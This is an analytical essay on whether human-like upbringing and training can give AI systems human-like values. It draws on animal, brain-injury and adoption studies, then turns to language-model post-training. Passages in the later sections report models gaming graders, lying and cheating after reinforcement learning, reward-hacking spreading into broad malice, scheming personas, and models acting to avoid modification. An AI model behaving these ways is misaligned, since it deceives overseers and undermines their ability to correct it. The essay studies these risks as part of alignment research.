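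Both species greeted and followed the caregiver more than the stranger, and spent more time touching her. They also explored more when she was there, and waited by the door more when left with the stranger. The wolves paced a great deal, a sign of stress, but much less when the caregiver came back. Hansen Wheat and colleagues noted that the Budapest wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs still lived with their caregivers. That could explain why those wolves showed no preference.

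In a published comment, Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), members of the Budapest group, objected that the animals already knew the test room, although the test relies on an unfamiliar place to cause mild stress. The caregiver had looked after all the animals as part of a team, and all 12 dogs came from two litters. The wolves were also afraid of the stranger, and an animal can prefer a familiar person out of fear without being attached to that person.

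Hansen Wheat replied in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* that the wolves had plainly been stressed, even in a familiar room, and had still told the two people apart. The caregiver had also spent more time with the animals than anyone else. Some support comes from *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* (2020), in which adult wolves in an unfamiliar place showed stress when separated from their handler and tried to regain contact. Gácsi and colleagues accept that hand-raised wolves form bonds with people and prefer them to strangers, and much of the disagreement is therefore about whether those bonds should be called "attachment".

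The wolves' fear of the stranger may matter more for the question of values. Both species had met unfamiliar people since they were eight weeks old, with a caregiver there to support them, and were used to groups of 10 to 15. Yet the wolves crouched when the stranger was present and sometimes tucked in their tails, while the dogs showed no detectable fear. Both had come to like the person who raised them, but only the dogs seemed to extend their trust to someone new. Gácsi and colleagues suspect that the wolves were poorly socialized. If so, the same socialization was still enough for the dogs, so the two species differed as learners.

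The obvious explanation is that dogs find human company more rewarding than wolves do, and strange humans less frightening. *Deference or sociability* (2026) cites evidence that a genetic change much more common in dogs than in wolves goes with friendlier behaviour, although critics have questioned the studies' design. Changes in the corresponding human genes cause Williams–Beuren syndrome, which tends to make people unusually sociable. If this explanation is right, the puppies, like the two children who helped a classmate, had the same experiences but different rewards.

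Domestication alone doesn't produce this response to people. Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024), in *Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient*, gave the Strange Situation Test to young pigs and dogs that lived as companions in human homes. Only the dogs distinguished between their owner and a stranger in ways that indicate attachment. Both species are domesticated, but people bred pigs for meat rather than company.

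### Two people injured in infancy

Species differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. An injury to one region of a human brain is a more specific difference. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Surgeons had removed a tumour from one when he was three months old, and a vehicle had run over the other at fifteen months. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had turned out normally.

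The boy with the tumour recovered well and developed at the usual pace. In his early school years he had only mild trouble with behaviour and with other children, but by the age of nine he lacked motivation and had little social life. As adults, both patients had normal basic cognitive abilities, but according to Greene and Haidt (2002) they lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, all without apparent remorse. Attempts to correct their behaviour had failed.

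Adults who suffer the same kind of damage often behave badly too, but they still know the moral rules they learned before the damage. These two did not reason well about morality even in theory. The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* puts their moral reasoning at the level of a ten-year-old. Anderson and colleagues infer that the early damage had kept them from learning complex moral rules.

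Of these cases, this is the most serious challenge to the third premise. The prefrontal cortex belongs to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, and as far as anyone knows, the injuries spared the innate reward circuits deeper in the brain. The upbringing was good and general intelligence was normal, yet the usual values did not form. Pope had cited the brain's ability to put idle regions to new uses, but here the rest of the cortex failed to take over from the damaged part in some twenty years.

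However, Anderson and colleagues also found that the patients' bodies did not react normally to the threat of punishment, and that the patients paid little attention to the future consequences of their decisions. They may therefore have learned less from a scolding than their siblings did. If so, the injury changed their values by changing what they learned, even though the innate circuits were intact.

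Two patients are also very few, and they may not be typical, since researchers heard about them because they behaved badly. A child with the same injury who grew up considerate might never have come to a neurologist's attention. A difficult child also changes how parents behave, so even siblings in a good home don't get quite the same upbringing.

### Adopted children at inherited risk

Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. *Heritable and nonheritable pathways* (Hyde and colleagues, 2016) used this separation to study callous-unemotional behaviour, which includes a lack of guilt and concern for others, in 561 adopted children. The researchers recorded whether each birth mother had a history of severe antisocial behaviour. They observed how much positive reinforcement, such as praise, the adoptive mother gave when the child was 18 months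 old, and assessed the child's callousness at 27 months.

Adopted children tended to be more callous if their birth mothers had been more antisocial, even though these mothers had not raised them, and less callous if their adoptive mothers gave more positive reinforcement. The birth mother's history mattered less the more positive reinforcement the adoptive mother gave. According to the review *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a high level of reinforcement completely cancelled the inherited risk.

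The design deals with a problem in most research on parenting. Luke Hyde explained in Penn State's *Nature and nurture both matter* that parents usually provide both the upbringing and the genes, so a harsh parent with a callous child may have passed on a shared tendency. Adoptive parents can't have passed it on genetically. But a cheerful, responsive toddler attracts more praise, so some of the link could reflect the child's effect on the mother. Birth mothers also provide the prenatal environment as well as genes, and an antisocial mother may be more likely to smoke or drink during pregnancy. Callousness at 27 months is an early sign that many children outgrow, and the study can't show what the children valued as adults.

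Another analysis of the same families suggests that the children may have inherited fearlessness. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, a clinical review, reports that fearlessness in the birth mother predicted fearlessness in the child at 18 months, which in turn predicted callousness at 27 months. Very positive parenting also reduced this risk. Fearless children presumably mind scolding less, so they would learn less from the usual punishments but could still learn from praise. On this reading, the best upbringing for a child depends on which events that child finds rewarding.

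The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape values through training, because a treatment that suits most children can be adjusted for those it suits less well. But every child in the study had a human brain and some capacity to respond to praise. The study shows that training works across a range of human brains, and the examples of wolves and pigs suggest that it does not work on every kind of brain.

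### A human with a dog's brain

One critic of shard theory imagined a child with a dog's brain in a human body who received a human upbringing. The child would surely grow up with different values from other people, so the critic concluded that architecture matters more than shard theorists allow.

A defender first answered that the experiment doesn't keep experience the same. A dog's brain would be badly suited to a human body, and the child would live with that mismatch every day. The simplest explanation for why humans don't value tail-chasing is that they have no tails. When pressed further, the defender agreed that the child's values would differ, and argued that architecture could cause the difference in only two ways.

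One way is through reward. Dogs and humans probably have different innate responses to tastes and smells, so the child would come to love different foods. The other way is through ability. A dog's brain might never learn to read, and a child who can't read never has the rewarding experiences that lead other people to value reading. The defender claimed that once rewards and abilities are fixed, architecture makes little further difference. Deafness, for example, should affect a person's values in the same way whether the cause is in the ear or in the brain. Similarly, a child with a dog's brain but human rewards should end up with values like those of a person with comparable cognitive disabilities.

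This reply greatly limits the claim that values are independent of architecture. Between species, and perhaps between individual humans, rewards and abilities nearly always differ when brains do, so the claim applies to cases like Chan's two large networks but hardly ever to animals or people.

To test the reply, researchers would need learners that differ in layout but not in reward or ability. None of the cases provides them.

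| Learners compared | Difference in what rewards or punishes them | Difference in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gua and Donald | Probable | Large, especially in speech |
| Wolf and dog puppies | Probable: dogs are more drawn to people, wolves more afraid of strangers | Small, except in tasks that involve people |
| Adults injured in infancy and their siblings | Threats of punishment had less effect on the injured | Normal general intelligence, poor attention to consequences |
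| Adopted children with high and low inherited risk | Probable: less fear in some at high risk | No obvious difference |

The puppies and the adopted children come closest to isolating the reward channel, since the learners being compared seem to have similar general abilities. Both cases fit the defender's view, but they don't show that brain layout has no effect of its own, because nobody has measured the rewards precisely enough to subtract their effect. The injured adults are the most likely exception. A defender can still attribute their behaviour to weaker punishment or poor foresight. But if the defender treats any change in how a lesson registers as a change in reward, and any change in what a person can learn as a change in ability, then no injury could count against the reply.

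The reply also seems to leave out inductive bias, a third way architecture can affect values. Two of the learners in the helping example behaved identically in training, yet only one became more likely to help children it couldn't see. The defender could say the other learner lacked the ability to represent need separately from a face, but that stretches "ability" to cover a difference that no test on familiar cases would have revealed.

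The defender's example of deafness suggests a way to look for such effects in people. Researchers could compare the values of adults born deaf because of an inner-ear fault with those of adults whose hearing nerve or auditory brain regions never worked. If the two groups had the same degree of hearing loss, learned to sign at the same age and grew up in similar families, the defender would expect their values not to differ. The hard part would be finding people in the second group whose condition affected only their hearing.

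## Objectives and experience: how far a network's training can resemble a human upbringing

The hand-raised wolves at least shared rooms, meals and games with the people who raised them, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. The fourth premise is that developers can still give a network reward and experience close enough to a human's. Current models are a natural test of that premise.

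*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting "base model" continues a text but doesn't respond to it. Given a quiz question, it may produce another quiz question, because that is what usually follows one. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it to imitate good answers, then have people compare pairs of its own answers and train it on their judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

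| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predicting the senses and earning innate rewards, both at once | Predicting text, then scoring well with graders |
| Source of experience | A body, a home and other people's reactions | Mostly other people's writing, later its own attempts at tasks |
| Amount of language | Roughly 100 million words by the early teens | Trillions of words |
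| Order | Rewards from birth, before any concepts | Concepts first, rewards later |
| Who gives the reward | Circuits in the child's own brain, which other people often set off | Human raters, models that predict their ratings, programs that check answers |
| What earns it | Food, warmth, comfort, company | Answers people prefer, correct solutions, finished tasks |
| Learning during use | Never stops | Connection strengths usually stay fixed after release |
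| Bodily needs | Hunger, pain, tiredness | None |

A person hearing words at a child's pace would need more than a million years to hear ten trillion of them. But the kind of experience probably matters more for values than the amount. A model trains on thousands of descriptions of remorse, but it never breaks a friend's toy and watches the friend cry. It also has no hunger or thirst from which a desire for juice could develop, although it can learn from text how thirsty people behave.

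Learning during use affects how well people seem to generalize. When a woman who learned kindness from her classmates meets her first colleagues as an adult, their reactions start to reward or discourage whatever she tries. Byrnes makes a similar point about future AIs in *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay on why he expects alignment to be hard. Once a continuously learning system has acted in a new situation, the situation is no longer new, and reward can correct its mistakes. This doesn't work for actions nobody can undo or experiences the learner deliberately avoids, such as a first dose of an addictive drug. Some of what looks like human generalization may therefore be further training, which a model with fixed connection strengths doesn't get.

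### Human behaviour without human rewards

The central difference between a network's training and a human upbringing is the objective. A model trained to predict human writing has to predict behavior that comes from people's values, and it can then behave the same way without having received the rewards that formed those values.

Suppose a model were trained to predict written accounts of thousands of days in the life of the learner from the helping example. It would learn how often the learner helped visible children (0.87) and unseen ones (0.72). If developers then had the model choose the learner's next action, it would show the same preference for visible children, although nobody had rewarded the model for helping.

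This gives developers a way to get human-like behaviour even if the fourth premise is false, because the people who wrote the text have already had the rewards. In Pope's comparison, however, the model is closer to the photograph than to the repainted picture. It matches the features that show up in writing and may lack others. If the original learner went to work on a helpline, new rewards would bring its two probabilities closer together. The model would change in the same way only if it had learned from its text how such work changes people.

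### Why Byrnes thinks people don't imitate like this

Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain works like pretraining, which turns an observation directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a". In a person, hearing a word and saying it are separate processes, since speech requires commands to the mouth. He thinks people imitate each other only because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, a teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

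He adds that a person without social drives learns only facts from watching others. If they see a man queue for ice cream, they learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but they join only if they already want some. Most people also want to fit in to some degree.

If he is right, the second premise fails for most of what a language model learns, because its human-like habits didn't form through reward. Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this by guessing how likely a model is to correctly prove a difficult theorem after each stage of training. The last column converts his guesses into doublings, the number of times the probability would have to double to rise that far.

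| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

By this measure, pretraining contributes 95% of the improvement, slightly less than Byrnes's figure. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) cites supporting research, in which reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may not have produced fundamentally new patterns of reasoning.

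However, a training stage that adds little ability can still greatly change a model's motives. The last two stages in the table make a correct proof 300 times as likely. Suppose one in a thousand of the characters a model can imitate is a schemer. If those two stages also multiplied the odds of a schemer by 300, schemers would account for almost a quarter of the model's behaviour.

One reader objected that children also absorb much of their culture without reward. Infants come to expect hidden objects to go on existing, and children who learn a language also pick up its assumptions about who causes what. They might absorb kindness in the same way, as how everyone behaves. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks expect hidden objects to persist even if they have never met another animal, so culture need not be the cause. He added that even in an honest society people know they could lie,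 and that whether they do depends on what they want.

Byrnes's reply is more convincing about motives than about knowledge. Pope and Turner agree that children learn a great deal by prediction, and this surely includes what the people around them consider fair. Byrnes only needs to add that knowing a norm is different from wanting to follow it, as the sociopaths he has known illustrate. But ordinary children hear about norms and are rewarded for following them at the same time, so everyday observation can't show how much each contributes.

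### Whether more reinforcement learning erodes the benefit

Byrnes thinks current models seem nice mainly because they imitate human writing. He divides a base model's behaviour into kindness that stays kind, kindness that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as incoherence or bad temper. In human writing, real kindness is much more common than the treacherous kind. Training on people's preferences removes most of the incoherence and bad temper, but raters can't tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so their ratio stays roughly as it was in the text.

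Developers also usually limit how far this training can move the model from the base model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains. By contrast, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to make treachery more common relative to real kindness, and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He accepts that some of this came from faulty tasks that rewarded cheating, which developers can fix.

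A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* was more hopeful, suggesting that reinforcement learning might make a model better at pursuing goals while leaving the goals human-like, because the model began by imitating humans.

The evidence so far is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as its reinforcement learning went on, which fits Byrnes's prediction. By contrast, the interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* was surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become while still behaving in a friendly way. Both sorts of kindness would produce friendly behaviour, so the o3 result is stronger evidence. But it comes from a run without safety training, which developers normally add before release.

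Byrnes worries most about a kind of AI, not yet built, that would learn all its behaviour by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do. It would not learn kindness from human writing, so any kindness would have to come from its reward function.

### Selecting a character or building a motive

A model's values come mainly from human writers if post-training only brings out a character the model already knew from text, but they come from the developers' rewards if post-training builds new motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues mostly for the first possibility. In its account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

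In the strictest version of this idea, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A character's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by the probability that the character would act as the example shows. Suppose a model starts with the shares in the table and developers train it on code with security holes that no user asked for. A conscientious programmer would write such code 1% of the time, a careless one 10% and a malicious one 50%.

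| Character | Before | After one example | After three examples | After three, if the user asked for the holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 39% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 39% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 22% | 93% | 1% |

Nothing changes in the last column because all three characters are assumed equally likely to write the code when a user asks for it. This would explain why cheating spread to other misbehaviour in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, and why telling the model that cheating was acceptable stopped the spread. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

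They also cite evidence from inside networks. Researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it became broadly malicious. One internal feature largely controlled this change, and the same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Emotions may work similarly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content in the activity of base models as accurately as in finished assistants, and that post-training rearranged these representations but did not create them.

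Changing the characters a model reads about can change the assistant directly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters, with no examples of how an assistant should behave, and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant. For instance, a model might learn from the stories that friendly, helpful people talk about crows in response to some trigger, and then do the same as an assistant. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues produced better-behaved assistants by adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text, and worse-behaved ones by adding descriptions of harmful AIs.

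Other findings fit selection less well. In one test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many such tests, the base model showed hardly any preference. Post-training apparently gave the model a preference that affected its output even when it wasn't speaking as the Assistant.

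Post-training can also teach new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that better performance alone can't show whether training created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. The same caution applies to motives. An assistant that becomes more honest may have acquired a new concern for honesty or may be imitating honest people more consistently.

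Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a model could develop a new motive that none of its characters has. If developers reward the model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to a different character whenever a user seems bored. Each character might care only about being funny or wise, so studying the characters would not reveal that the system as a whole pursues engagement.

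Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to leave more room for such motives. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression is that thinking of assistants as human-like characters worked as well at the end of that year as before. They don't know how complete an explanation this view provides.

Even with complete selection, training would differ from a human upbringing. A person's values develop within one life and have years to conflict and adjust to each other, whereas an assistant may combine fragments of many people's characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the result could be a patchwork that values things nobody intended, and proposes shaping the assistant's character from the start of pretraining. That would bring the order of training closer to a child's, although the model would still learn from text and not from how others responded to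 it.

### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Language models learn from text what people mean by "honest", "helpful" and "harmful" before developers reward them for anything, whereas children receive rewards long before they understand honesty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks learning these concepts first makes them more likely to shape a model's motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes because they had no concept of genes. He acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Models also learn about tests and graders from the same text, so reward-seeking has the same advantage.

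Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs strange drives that become catastrophic in a powerful system. He points out that current models' misbehaviour usually has a recognizable aim, such as finishing a task or avoiding modification, although he finds it plausible that their motives are stranger than they look. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the consequences of strange motives.

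An AI that reshaped the world according to its own long-term goals, and accepted no correction, would need almost exactly the right values. Carlsmith thinks developers should not try to build one, and should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Such an AI could refuse reliably even if the concepts behind its refusals were unlike ours. He compares this with image classifiers, which are dependable enough for practical use even though they make some mistakes no person would make.

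The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because mislabeling a cat does little harm, while a powerful AI might do serious damage by failing once. Carlsmith's own standard is that the refusals must hold in every situation the AI actually meets where it could do such damage. He also admits that strange motives are harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people.

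If he is right, developers don't need much of the fourth premise, because a network can learn a few firm refusals without anything like a human childhood. But with only those refusals, it would lack some of what made human values attractive. A refusal to seize power doesn't prevent other harms, whereas a person who cares about others can recognize a kind of harm that nobody warned them about.

### Training with moral rewards

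Some researchers have tried to put moral rewards into training directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows:

| Choices | Model's points | Points for both together |
|---|---|---|
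| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 4 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

They trained separate copies of the model with different rewards. The selfish copy's reward was its own points, and the utilitarian copy's was both players' total. The deontological copy, named after the school of ethics that judges actions by rules, got a reward of -3 if it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The prompt told every copy to get the highest score it could, so the moral rewards ran counter to the prompt.

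Against an opponent that always repeated the model's previous move, the selfish copy learned to defect and the utilitarian copy learned to cooperate. The deontological copy almost completely stopped breaking its rule. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward didn't penalize defecting against a defector. When the researchers switched a selfish copy to moral rewards halfway through training, it partly unlearned its selfishness.

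Tennant and colleagues then tested the copies on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves. The deontological copy still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian copy did worse because it nearly always cooperated, even in a game where defecting was sometimes better for the two players together.

The table of points suggests why. In the training game, cooperating always adds 2 points to the two players' total, which becomes 6 instead of 4 if the opponent cooperates and 4 instead of 2 if the opponent defects. "Cooperate" and "do what is best for both" therefore earned the same reward, so training couldn't favor one over the other, as in the coin game.

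Other tests suggested that the model had partly linked what it learned to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two move names used in training, its behaviour changed. It also tended to choose between those names in its usual pattern in unrelated prompts that contained no payoffs.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resembled the training game too closely to prove that the moral lesson generalized. It makes a similar complaint about work that used examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, trained GPT-4o on 400 worked examples for each of two characters, one selfish and one moral. *MoralReason* proposes to train a model's moral reasoning as well as its final choice. That would be closer to how parents teach, since they usually want a child to know why hitting is wrong.

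As of 2025, imitating human text had not made such training unnecessary. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games where acting morally lowered their payoff, and none behaved morally throughout. They were especially likely to lapse in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponent behaved badly. Many people would probably lapse in the same situations, so some of these lapses could be faithful imitation.

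### A simulated upbringing

All these methods start from a model already trained on text about human life. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, proposed raising agents from scratch in simulated societies. The agents would have simulated bodies, grow up among their own kind and learn from how others reacted to them. Their world would contain no computers, and they would know nothing about ours, so they would have no reason to suspect a test and pretend to be good. Developers would observe how the agents treated each other, keep the designs and upbringings that produced the most altruistic ones, and try again, much as Turing had suggested for his child machine.

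Cannell wants the agents to learn what others value and to care about it. Where that is too difficult, the agents could instead aim to increase others' "empowerment", roughly their ability to influence their own future. That way, an agent could help someone without knowing exactly what they wanted.

The proposal addresses several rows of the table, including the order of training, the source of experience and learning during use. It is also relevant to a criticism of shard theory, that people learn to cooperate because they live among others of similar power who can resist them. A defender of the theory replied that only the rewards triggered by other people's reactions matter, and that developers can supply those without equality of power. The agents in Cannell's world would have both the rewards and peers of similar power, but an agent that left to work for humans might suddenly be far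 more capable than anyone around it.

The secrecy that makes the test trustworthy also keeps the agents from reading most human writing, because they must not know about computers. They would therefore lose the source of human-like behaviour that current models depend on. They might also learn to care about the inhabitants of their own world but not about us. Cannell's full plan is still a proposal.

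### Designed social drives

An agent raised in Cannell's world would still need a reward function that made other agents' happiness matter to it. Byrnes has worked for years on how human brains do this. He intends the work as a starting point for the AI he expects, which would learn all its behaviour from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that the innate basis of compassion and norm-following would fit into dozens to hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are.

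Byrnes concentrates on two drives. One makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer, and the other makes it pleasant to have their approval. A powerful AI that cared only about how people felt might keep everyone permanently drugged, and one that cared only about their approval might manipulate them into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that the wish for approval can develop into pride in being honest and respecting others' choices, as it does in many people, and that this would restrain the first drive. He doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

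He also considers where such pride should come from. A person may become honest because someone they admire praises honesty, but they can win that praise just as easily by seeming honest. Byrnes would prefer an AI that hated being confused, and so came to value clear and truthful explanation, first for itself and then for others. He thinks his own scrupulousness developed this way, though one person's introspection is weak evidence.

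The drives would also need a way to recognize people. Human brains seem to use crude cues such as faces and voices, so some people feel for a teddy bear and others feel nothing for a foreigner. A developer could use existing software to detect faces and speech, but would also have to find the AI's learned concepts of human emotions and connect them to the reward. Byrnes has outlined these steps but hasn't implemented them. He expects his current plan to fail, though he calls it his favourite of those he knows.

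Even if he could copy human drives exactly, he would leave some out, such as spite and probably the pleasure people take in an enemy's misfortune. He also warns that our drives have only ever operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour in an AI. A developer who solved the problem of reward would still have to decide how much of the rest of a human life to supply.
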